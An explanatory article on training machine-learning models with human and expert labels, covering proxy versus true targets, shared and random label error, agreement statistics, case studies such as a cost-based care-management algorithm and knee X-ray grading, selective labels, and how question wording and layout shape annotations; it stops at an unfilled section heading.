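# Models trained on expert judgements and how well they generalise

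## What it means to train a model on human judgements

A model trained on human judgements is a machine-learning model whose training examples include answers supplied by people. Such models are used to read scans, screen comments and select patients for follow-up. Chatbot companies also use them, calling them reward models, to score a chatbot's replies. People supply the answers because the truth is too expensive to measure, would be known years too late, or in some cases is purely a matter of opinion.

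Models are trained on human judgements by supervised learning. A developer collects inputs, such as photographs, and pairs each one with a label, the output the model should give. The model starts out as a formula with many adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly runs the inputs through the formula, compares the outputs with the labels and adjusts the numbers to reduce the mismatch. The developer then tests the model on held-out cases, which were not used in training, and counts how often its outputs match their labels. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the labels are correct, so wrong labels push the model towards wrong answers during training and cause right answers to be counted as errors during testing.

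The true target is what the developer wants to predict, whether or not anyone can observe it. The proxy label is the recorded value that training uses in its place. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write these as Y\* and Y, and split model building into two steps. In the measurement step, someone chooses Y to stand in for Y\*. In the prediction step, the model learns to predict Y from the inputs. Held-out cases can test only the prediction step, because Y\* is not in the data. Developers often take the measurement step without saying so, by picking a column in a dataset.

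The usual name for labels, "ground truth", obscures the human decisions behind them. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, give the example of a popular benchmark that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The labels came from a field guide, and the benchmark groups mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, without recording which were which. That grouping is sensible for people gathering mushrooms to eat, but a model that scores perfectly on the benchmark has learned to predict "poisonous or of unknown edibility", and no amount of testing on the same data can separate the two.

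### Why a person's answer is there at all

Sometimes a human judgement replaces a measurement. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes targets that could be measured but are missing from the data for practical reasons. Diabetic eye screening is an example. Diabetes can cause sight-threatening swelling in the centre of the retina. A three-dimensional scan measures the swelling directly, but scanners are too expensive and awkward for mass screening, so programmes usually take a flat photograph, which a grader checks for deposits called hard exudates. A scan can then show whether the grader was right. *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs* (Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues, 2020) compared specialists' judgements with scans for about 1,000 photographs from a Bangkok hospital. Three retinal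 specialists identified 82–85% of the swollen eyes (their sensitivity) but correctly cleared only 45–50% of the others (their specificity).

No instrument can measure whether a comment is offensive. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous", which one labeller calls offensive both times it comes up and another calls inoffensive both times. Neither has made a mistake, because they have different thresholds for offensiveness. By contrast, a labeller who denies that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is would be making a mistake. For offensiveness, the human judgement is nearly the target itself, but the developer still has to decide whose judgement counts and under what conditions. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) defines the true label of a subjective item as the one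 that a specified adjudication procedure would assign. Under this definition, a tired rater can still be wrong if their label differs from the one the full procedure would have assigned. That the procedure captures offensiveness in any wider sense is a further assumption, which needs its own defence.

A diagnosis code fits neither description, because nobody entered it to answer the developer's question. Coders turn clinical notes into codes so that a hospital can bill, and developers later use the codes because they already exist. Coders have a good deal of latitude. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) reports that two teams coding the same 110 encounters agreed on only 73% of their codes. A code also doesn't always mean that the patient had the condition. *Validating Acute Coronary Syndrome ICD Codes as Training Labels for Clinical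 AI* (Amponsah, Bunney and colleagues, 2026) compared codes for acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and related emergencies) with the charts of 619,599 emergency visits. The codes picked up 94.4% of the charted cases, but only 72.4% of the coded visits had the diagnosis in the chart. In four out of five of the false alarms, the doctors had suspected the condition and then ruled it out, so the code meant something like "we looked for this". Amponsah's team considers the codes good enough to train a screening model, where missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, and that seems fair. The chart diagnosis is itself a judgement, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well the charts match the patients' actual conditions.

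Checking medical records for gaps requires a measurement that did not depend on a doctor's suspicion. UK Biobank, a large research cohort, has one because it tested every participant's blood at enrolment. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared those results with linked medical records for 186,449 people. Of the participants whose blood values fell in the diabetes range, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. Not all of these are missed diseases, since a clinician may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis. But the gaps were not random. Features such as age and recent contact with a general practice predicted which people with diabetes-range values had a diagnosis or treatment on record. In the tenth of people with the lowest predicted chance, 20% had one, compared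 with 98% in the tenth with the highest. Part of that signal may come from care that followed a diagnosis. A model trained on the codes in medical records can learn this pattern too.

### Error that averages out and error that does not

The eye specialists, the comment raters and the hospital coders all make two sorts of error. Random error differs between labellers or occasions, while shared error, also called label bias, is common to all of them. Averaging many labels reduces random error but not shared error. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height as an example. If someone is measured many times with an unbiased ruler, the average approaches their true height. The average height on dating websites remains too high however many profiles are collected, because men and women both overstate their height (men by more).

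A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each expert's label for a case is

$$L = T + S + R$$

where $T$ is the true value, $S$ is an error that every expert makes on that case, and $R$ is an error peculiar to one expert on one occasion. (Chew and colleagues divide the error more finely and fit a statistical model to it.) Let $S$ have variance 1 and $R$ variance 4, with all the parts independent. One expert's error variance is then 1 + 4 = 5. Averaging $n$ experts divides the random part by $n$ and leaves the shared part alone, which gives $1 + 4/n$. For four experts that is 2. For endlessly many it is 1, and there it stays. Going from one expert to four removes three units of error variance; hiring every other expert in the world removes one more. (A constant offset, where everybody reads two points too high on every case, does not show up in the variance at all, and averaging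 leaves that untouched as well.)

A second hypothetical profession has the proportions reversed, so that the shared error has variance 4 and the random error variance 1. A single expert is as inaccurate as before. But if the true values have variance 5 across cases, two experts from the original profession correlate at 0.6, and two from the new one at 0.9. Anyone who hired labellers for their agreement would choose the new profession, even though its panels can never get below an error variance of 4. High agreement shows only that the experts have something in common, which may be the truth or a habit they picked up in training.

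Measurement theory calls the two properties reliability, which is how far repeated labels of the same case agree, and validity, which is how far the labels track the true target. Jacobs and Wallach borrow the questions "can it be repeated?" and "is it right?" for them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) assigns random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. That is a good first approximation, but random error also harms validity until averaging repeated labels removes it, because a single noisy label tracks the truth badly.

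In cancer diagnosis, a model's judgements can be consistent without being correct. Health Imaging reported that the dermatologist Adewole Adamson and colleagues expected machine-learning diagnoses of early-stage cancer to be more consistent than human ones, while the field still lacked a gold standard for what counts as cancer under the microscope. Checking a measure against a second one doesn't settle whether it is correct if both have the same flaw. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, which counts arrests as offences. Its scores would probably correlate well with those of other tools that also count arrests.

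### Putting numbers on agreement and accuracy

Raw agreement is easy to misread, because two people who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of cases on which two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given the proportion of yes labels in each set. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

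The eye study gives the figures needed to calculate kappa between a specialist and the scan. About 27% of the eyes had the swelling. A specialist with 84% sensitivity and 45% specificity says "swollen" for about 63% of all eyes. By chance alone, the specialist would say "swollen" when the scan showed swelling in 0.27 × 0.63 = 0.17 of cases, and "not swollen" when it showed none in 0.73 × 0.37 = 0.27, so chance agreement, $p_e$, is 0.44. The specialist agreed with the scan on 56% of eyes. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.21, which is the value that Varadarajan and colleagues report. Someone who always answered "not swollen" would have been right 73% of the time but would have had a kappa of zero. In a second group of patients, where only 8% of eyes had the swelling, the graders' accuracy was 77% but their kappa was only 0.17.

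Between two experts, kappa measures reliability and nothing else. Shared error pushes it up.

Most models give a score rather than a yes or no, and the usual summary of those scores is the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. "Positive" here means labelled positive, so the choice of labels can change which model has the higher AUC. Jeong and colleagues trained one anaemia model on measured haemoglobin and another on whether a diagnosis appeared within five years. The haemoglobin model's AUC was 0.08 higher than the other's when both were tested against measured haemoglobin, but 0.06 lower when they were tested against later diagnoses. A developer with only the diagnoses would have picked the model that was worse at finding anaemia.

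### Reproducing the experts, tracking the target, and doing either somewhere new

Reports of a model's accuracy tend not to separate three questions: whether the model reproduces the experts' judgements, whether it tracks the true target, and whether either result holds for other people, places or periods. The third requires external validation, which means testing the finished model on cases from a source that supplied no training data.

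A model can reproduce human judgements well without this being evidence that it is right about what was judged. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski discusses GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that annotators tagged with emotions. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. "Approval" became the official label because two of them had included it. A language model trained on these consensus labels matched them better than 87% of the individual annotators did. The model successfully reproduced the results of the rule for combining answers, but this isn't evidence that it can identify what the writers felt, since the annotators didn't know either. The model also did poorly on other emotion datasets until its developers retrained it on labels from each one.

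Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, for distinguishing between reproducing a label and predicting the truth. The person using it imagines a model that predicts the proxy label perfectly, then lists the concerns that remain. These are usually problems with the label, which a better model will not fix. Diagnosis codes have several such problems. For example, Jeong and colleagues showed that, with the same inputs and the same number of people selected for testing, models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with unrecorded disease-range blood values than models trained on the blood tests.

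When a model trained on one set of experts' labels disagrees with a new set of experts, the disagreement alone cannot show which set was closer to the truth. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in 2019 watching radiology managers at an American hospital assess five AI tools. All five had high reported accuracy against experts' labels, but none met expectations in the hospital's pilots. The pilots mostly scored the tools against the hospital's own radiologists (for bone age, the average of two senior ones), so both the patients and the experts had changed. The results therefore don't show that the tools failed to track disease. One manager wondered whether the hospital's standards differed from those the tool had learned.

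A team usually chooses the target, writes the question that labellers will answer, combines their answers, and then checks some of the labels against a more accurate source. It then chooses the inputs, trains the model, and tests it, first in the setting the training data came from and then in new settings. Some teams then tune another system until the finished model scores it highly.

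## Choosing between expert judgement and a recorded outcome as the target

A developer can often choose as the target either an expert's judgement of each case, such as a radiologist's grade, or a recorded outcome, such as a hospital bill, an arrest or a patient's report of pain. Either can be a poor target, although outcomes look safer because they seem to leave opinion out. A recorded outcome was a poor target for a widely used hospital algorithm, as were experts' grades for knee X-rays.

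### Medical costs as a stand-in for medical need

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to rank patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used tools.

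The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the audit, patients above the 97th percentile of scores qualified automatically for the programme, and the software prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th. Cost was a defensible proxy for need, the true target, because sicker patients cost more on average, the programme existed partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs.

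The auditors had the algorithm's scores, inputs and target, as well as the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, which is far more than outside auditors usually get. They compared Black and White patients with the same score. The algorithm looked fair on costs, since Black patients in the top 5% of scores went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, which an ordinary held-out test would have missed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. These counts depend on what doctors chose to diagnose, so the auditors also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure, and found that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score.

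The cause was a gap between needing care and receiving it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the data had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to patients' relationships with doctors. (In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black.)

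In the audit's best-known result, a simulation raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no algorithm can know in advance. The increase therefore measures the size of the disparity, but doesn't forecast what a new target would achieve.

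The team tested the effect of changing the target by training three models in the same way, each on a different target, and then looking at the 3% of held-out patients each model ranked highest.

| Target used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
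| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. A developer comparing only accuracy could have missed that the choice of target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The manufacturer then repeated the audit on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess to 7,758. These results all come from stored records rather than from a programme that had switched targets.

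Doctors' enrolment decisions did little to correct the problem, so a model trained on them would have reproduced most of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance, whereas picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. The doctors had also seen information prompted by the algorithm, so their decisions were not an independent source of labels.

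### Radiologists' grades as a stand-in for what is wrong with a knee

Two members of the audit team later helped study a case where the experts' grade was the weaker target. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the 0-to-4 Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grade may overlook something inside it.

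The data included 36,369 observations of 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. Each observation was of one knee at one visit. Patients had filled in a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100, about pain during activities such as straightening the knee. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these pain scores from the X-rays of 2,877 patients, and tested it on the other 1,295.

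In the test group, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average than other patients'. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for 9% of it (95% confidence interval 3–16%). Adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it to 6.1 points, so the predictions accounted for 43% (33–56%). Neither measure predicted pain in individual knees well. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation and the grades explained 10%.

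The results would have looked much more impressive if the researchers had chosen the grades as their target. As a check on their methods, they trained the same kind of network to predict the grades, and it explained 87% of the variation. But that network accurately copied a scale that misses much of what matters to Black patients. The radiologists' work was still useful, because the main network had to predict the grade and 18 other features they had marked while it learned to predict pain. This steered it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.

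Pain scores are subjective. Two people with identical knees may answer the questionnaire differently because of mood, stress or how they use the scale, and if groups differ in these respects, averaging won't remove the resulting error in the label. But the network was given only X-rays, which don't show stress or answering habits, so these differences mostly make the pain scores noisier without giving the network anything to learn.

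This reply has a gap, because an X-ray might reveal something about who the patient is. The network could then learn that such patients tend to report more pain, without finding anything wrong with their knees. The researchers found that its predictions still tracked pain after they adjusted for race, income and education, and did so better than the grades within each group. They also retrained the network without any Black patients, so it could not have learned directly that Black patients report more pain. It still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse groups accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The researchers attributed this difference to diverse training data. The difference could also arise if part of the original result came from recognising race, so 43% may be somewhat too high. The claim that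 the grades miss something real seems well supported, although the researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network was using.

### Outcomes that exist for only some people

Every knee in that analysis had a pain score, but many other outcomes are recorded only if someone makes a particular decision. A court finds out whether a defendant commits another crime before trial only if a judge releases them. An employer sees how well applicants work only after hiring them, and a hospital has test results only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Training a model on such records leads to the selective labels problem. If $X$ stands for the inputs, $Y$ for the outcome and $D = 1$ for the decision that lets the outcome be seen, the model learns $P(Y = 1 \mid X, D = 1)$, but the developer wants $P(Y = 1 \mid X)$.

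The rearrest rate among released defendants can be far from the rate if everyone were released. Suppose 100 defendants have identical court records. A judge talks to each of them and releases the 40 who have steady jobs, of whom 10% are rearrested. Half of the other 60 would have been rearrested if released. The rate for the whole group would then be (4 + 30) / 100, or 34%, but the rate in the data is 10%. More data from the same judge would not help, because the court records don't include employment.

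Statisticians often correct for selection by giving extra weight to released defendants who resemble the detained ones. This works only if the records contain whatever the judge acted on and the judge released at least a few defendants of every type. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out that expertise itself can cause the second condition, known as positivity, to fail. If doctors can confidently rule out a disease in some patients, they never order the test for those patients, so there are no results to reweight.

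Selective labels are one of five ways a proxy can differ from the true target in the causal framework of Guerdan and colleagues. The framework is a diagram with arrows showing what influences what. Recorded inputs and unrecorded information both influence the decision, and in many settings the decision influences the true target and the proxy. A developer can start by checking whether the decision has that influence. A moderator's verdict doesn't change how toxic a comment is, so the only one of the five that is a concern is outcome measurement error, a systematic difference between proxy and target like the one between cost and need.

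If the decision does affect the outcome, four more concerns arise. Selective labels leave outcomes missing. Intervention effects occur when the decision changes what happens, so a patient who was in great danger looks low-risk in the records because treatment worked. Selection bias occurs when past decisions depended on people's characteristics, leaving some groups over- or under-represented in the data. Confounding occurs when something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome, as the defendants' jobs did. Intervention effects may be the easiest of these to overlook. Guerdan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary prediction underestimates risk for the high-risk people who respond best to help, who are the people a support programme most needs to find.

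These problems can combine. In *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the care-management data to measure how often cost misrepresented need. The false positive rate, which is the share of low-need patients whose costs were high, was 37% outside the programme and 64% among enrolled patients. The false negative rate, which is the share of high-need patients whose costs were low, was 39% outside the programme and 13% among enrolled patients. The researchers think closer supervision may have raised enrolled patients' costs, but enrolment wasn't random, so some of the difference could reflect who was enrolled. Either way, a correction that assumed the same error rate for everybody would be wrong for enrolled patients.

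Deploying a model adds to the difficulty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* treats the introduction of a model as a change of policy, because the model's scores alter decisions, which in turn alter outcomes. Those outcomes may later become training data.

### Using experts where they agree and outcomes elsewhere

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a way to use both expert judgements and recorded outcomes as labels. Their main case is the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives about 15,000 calls a year. Call workers decide which calls to investigate, with help from a model that predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from the home. The county chose removal as the target because it is serious and depends relatively little on individual opinion. But the workers have to judge whether a child is at risk, and many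 families in that situation need support rather than separation. The workers' past decisions reflect this wider kind of risk, but also the workers' mistakes. Only one worker assesses each call, so nobody can directly measure agreement between workers.

The method trains a model to predict the workers' decisions from the recorded inputs, then selects the cases where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. The model must be calibrated, meaning that when it gives a decision a probability of 95%, workers made that decision about 95% of the time. If calls were assigned to workers at random, such a high probability would imply that different workers would have made the same decision. It also suggests that the decision didn't depend on something said in the call but missing from the data, since that would have made it harder to predict.

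Calls are not assigned at random, however. Night-shift workers hear different calls from day-shift workers, and if one worker handles nearly all calls of a certain type, the model's certainty may reflect only that worker's habits. The second step therefore estimates how much each prediction depends on each worker. For worker $h$, who handled $n_h$ cases, the influence on the prediction for case $x$ is

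$$I_h(x) = \frac{1}{n_h} \left. \frac{\partial \hat{P}(D = 1 \mid x)}{\partial \varepsilon} \right|_{\varepsilon = 0}$$

where training gives each of that worker's cases a weight of $1 + \varepsilon$ and every other case a weight of 1. In words, it is how fast the prediction would move if that worker's past decisions counted for slightly more. An approximation gives the answer without retraining the model for every worker.

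A case passes this step if no worker has more than a negligible influence on it, or if the influence is spread over enough workers and mostly pushes towards the predicted decision. To measure the spread, the method ranks workers from most to least influential and takes the average rank, weighted by influence. This average is 1 if one worker has all the influence and 10.5 if 20 workers have equal influence. For the hotline, De-Arteaga's team required an average above 4 and more than 80% of the influence in the predicted direction.

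The third step builds a new label from the worker's decision $D$ and the recorded outcome $Y$:

$$Y^{A} = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the case passes both steps} \\ Y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The worker's actual decision must also match the confident prediction, so an unusual decision on a routine case doesn't become a label. The final step is to train a new model on $Y^{A}$. A developer who trusts only the experts' decisions to investigate, or only their decisions not to, can use just those. The method also helps with selective labels. When workers consistently turn away a type of call, no outcomes exist for it, so the method uses their decision as the label.

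Combining expert decisions with the recorded outcome improves on using the outcome alone if, among the cases that pass, the experts' decisions match the true target more often than the recorded outcome does. The data can't show whether they do.

De-Arteaga's team first tested the method in simulations, where they could define the true target. They took vital signs from real emergency patients, made up a rule for who needed priority, and simulated 20 experts who judged some patients very accurately and others badly. A model trained on the recorded outcome, hospital admission, had an AUC of 0.80 for predicting true need. Models trained on the experts' decisions ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, which is roughly guessing or worse, but models trained on the mixed labels reached 0.86. Expert decisions can therefore be useful in part even when they are nearly useless as a full set of labels. The result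 is less surprising because the simulation satisfied the method's assumption that experts are right where they agree. Guerdan and colleagues warn that researchers often design synthetic tests around the problem that their method solves.

The harder test used 46,544 hotline calls from 2010 to 2014, before the county had introduced its model. The team checked predictions against removal and against two outcomes not used to train any of the models: whether the social worker who visited found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. They compared the quarter of investigated calls that each model scored highest. The model trained on workers' decisions picked out more substantiated calls and more families who were offered services than the model trained on removals, but far fewer removals. The mixed-label model did considerably better than the removal model on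 the two outcomes not used in training, and about as well on removals.

This is good evidence that removal leaves out risks that call workers notice, but weaker evidence that the mixed labels are closer to the truth. Only investigated calls have outcomes, so the test excludes calls that workers turned away. Substantiation and services also depend on the judgement of people in the same child-welfare system, who may overlook the same things as the call workers.

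The method can filter out a bias that only some experts hold or that they apply inconsistently, but not one that every expert always applies. In another set of simulations, De-Arteaga's team made the experts biased against women. When half of the experts turned away every woman, the mixed-label model still had an AUC of 0.82, slightly above the outcome model's 0.80, because the experts' disagreement kept most of those decisions out of the labels. When every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority, the mixed-label model's AUC was 0.81, because the decisions weren't predictable enough to be used as labels. But when every expert turned away every woman, its AUC fell to 0.60, because the method treated their shared rule as expert knowledge.

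A large change in whom the model selects may be a warning sign of bias. In the failed simulation, switching to mixed labels shifted the difference between women's and men's selection rates by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased simulations. On the hotline, the share of top-scoring calls that involved a Black child barely differed, at 50.0% with mixed labels and 48.8% with removals. But a shift doesn't prove bias. In care management, a better target changed the share of Black patients, as it should have.

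### A procedure for choosing the target

Before looking at the available data, the developer should write down the true target and the decision that the model will inform. The target should be described specifically, as in "patients whose health would suffer most without extra nursing", because almost any column could seem to measure something as vague as "high-risk patients". The developer can then ask the following questions about each candidate column.

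1. **Would a perfect prediction of this label be good enough?** This is the Oracle Test, and cost fails it, because perfect predictions of cost would still have passed over sicker Black patients. If a recorded outcome fails here, a different outcome may be a better replacement than expert judgement. The hospital's own records already contained measures of health.

2. **Who has no recorded outcome, and why?** An outcome is a strong candidate if everyone has one, or if past decisions varied enough for every type of case to have some. If experts always decided certain cases the same way, there is no outcome to learn from in those cases. That favours a mixture, provided there is a separate reason to trust the experts there.

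3. **Does the decision change the outcome?** If so, the developer needs to predict what would happen under a stated decision, such as no enrolment, and this takes causal methods and their assumptions. An expert's assessment made before the decision avoids part of the problem. If the decision has no effect, the recorded outcome is easier to defend.

4. **Do people with the same true need get the same label?** Answering this requires a second measurement, such as the blood tests in the care-management audit. A systematic difference between groups counts against a bill and a radiologist's grade alike.

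5. **How would the experts know?** Their judgement is a better candidate if they see relevant information that the outcome leaves out, if they later learn whether they were right, and if they decided without seeing a model's score. Agreement adds little if it comes from a rule that they all learned.

6. **Does each candidate capture something that the other misses?** On the hotline, removals identified the gravest cases and workers' decisions identified a wider range of risks, which is a good reason to mix them. Where one candidate is simply a noisier version of the other, the better one should do.

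If more than one candidate label remains, the developer can train a model on each and compare the people they select, as the care-management team did. It also helps to test each model against several outcomes, as a later section explains. The cases on which the models disagree are most worth measuring properly. If no candidate remains, the developer needs a new label, which may mean asking the patients, as the knee study's questionnaire did.

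## Writing the question and choosing who answers it

When a label is a person's judgement, someone has to write the question that produces it, and the wording affects the answers. Survey researchers have known this for decades. For instance, people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. A labelling task is also a survey, so a model trained on the answers also learns the effects of the wording.

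### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

Suppose a school wants a model that spots breaches of its dress code. It could ask labellers whether each outfit includes a short skirt and let a computer apply the code, or it could ask them directly whether the outfit breaks the code. The first method seems more objective. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether the two methods produce the same labels.

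The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments on a forum. Each code banned three features. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments for each code, and 20 people labelled every item under each version of the question. In the factual version, labellers said whether each feature was present without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a labeller ticked any of the three. In the normative version, labellers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

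The 3,373 labellers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and nobody answered more than one version for the same code. The researchers released batches of jobs for one version after another, and whoever took a job joined that version's group, so assignment was not strictly random. The difference between the versions remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics, although only some of the labellers had supplied that information.

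The factual question produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The share of items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5% of comments to 37.8% of meals, and was 63% among meals on which the factual labellers disagreed substantially. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to report the feature when they were judging a violation. For example, they were less likely to call a dog large if the answer could bar it from the building. Telling the factual labellers what the question was for, such as that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap.

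Balagopalan's team then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on held-out items with normative labels. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did from adding 20–40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. A team with a poor model might buy more labels when asking a different question would have helped more.

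The gap would probably be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately picked items that arguably had at least one banned feature. Testing against normative labels also favoured the models trained on them. That test is fair if the school wants to reproduce people's verdicts, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that factual questions make a model harsher because people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone, but not when they are describing features, since a wrong description hurts nobody. They did not test this directly, but they checked two rival explanations. Asking whether an item "complied" with the code instead of whether it "violated" it made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict. The if-then rule may also add some violations, because it gives labellers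 several chances to make a mistake, while a single question about the code gives them only one. For example, if a labeller has a 10% chance of wrongly ticking each of three absent features, independently, they will tick at least one on 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the clean items.

The factual question is still the right one when the goal is to detect the fact itself, such as deposits in a retinal photograph, or when a person will make the final judgement using the model's description. It suits an institution that wants its rule applied exactly as written and regards leniency as a mistake. Feature labels also remain usable if the rule changes. But a developer who derives verdicts from them should check the results on a test set of verdicts that people gave directly.

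### Ratings, comparisons and the order of questions

Chatbot developers mostly ask people which of two replies is better, because they expect comparisons to be more reliable than ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge the same 720 pairs of replies both ways, rating each reply from 1 to 5 on one occasion and choosing between the two on another. Agreement between students was about the same either way, with a kappa of 0.40 for direct choices and 0.38 for preferences inferred from the ratings.

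The labels were less alike than that suggests. The same student judging the same pair gave the same answer in both formats only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as an answer. Students also disagreed with each other on different pairs in each format, with only about 25% overlap. A developer who discards "ambiguous" items may therefore be discarding items that are ambiguous only in the format used. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, though, and a tighter definition might have made the labels agree more across formats.

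A yes-or-no question forces annotators to label borderline cases as one or the other. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends offering an "in-between" label, if only to collect the difficult cases and work on them separately. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, point out that coding every unclear text as "no" may raise agreement while making the labels less valid. They prefer to report a range. If 40 texts out of 100 are clearly "yes" and 15 are unclear, the true share is between 40% and 55%.

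Even the layout of the screen matters. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts of the same two questions about 3,000 tweets, which were whether each tweet was hate speech and whether it was offensive language. The definitions were the same in all five layouts.

| Layout | Labels of "offensive" | Labels of "hate speech" |
|---|---|---|
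| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

In the last two layouts, people answered "yes" to each question more often when it came first, perhaps because they were tired by the second round. They answered "yes" least often to both questions on the single screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They trained a model on each set of labels and tested it on labels pooled from all five layouts. The single-screen model was the least accurate for offensive language, though only by two or three percentage points.

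Language models' labels also depend on how the task is designed. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same tweets under 12 task designs. Across designs, the share of tweets given each label had a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with about 3 for people across the five layouts. The comparison is rough because the designs and the layouts varied different things. Presenting six tweets at a time instead of one lowered the rate of "offensive" labels by 5.9 points on average, and asking for a confidence score raised it by 2.3. A model that repeated the same task gave nearly the same labels, with a median kappa of 0.91, so checking only for repeatability would not have revealed these effects.

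People's labelling also drifts over time. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked items from research papers as annoying or not. One of them applied the label to 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in a first batch and 10.0% in a second, labelled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected all kinds of item alike and did little to distort comparisons between them. Hidden repeats measured each person's consistency. One gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. There is little reason to omit shuffling or hidden repeats, since both take little effort.

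### What labellers should see

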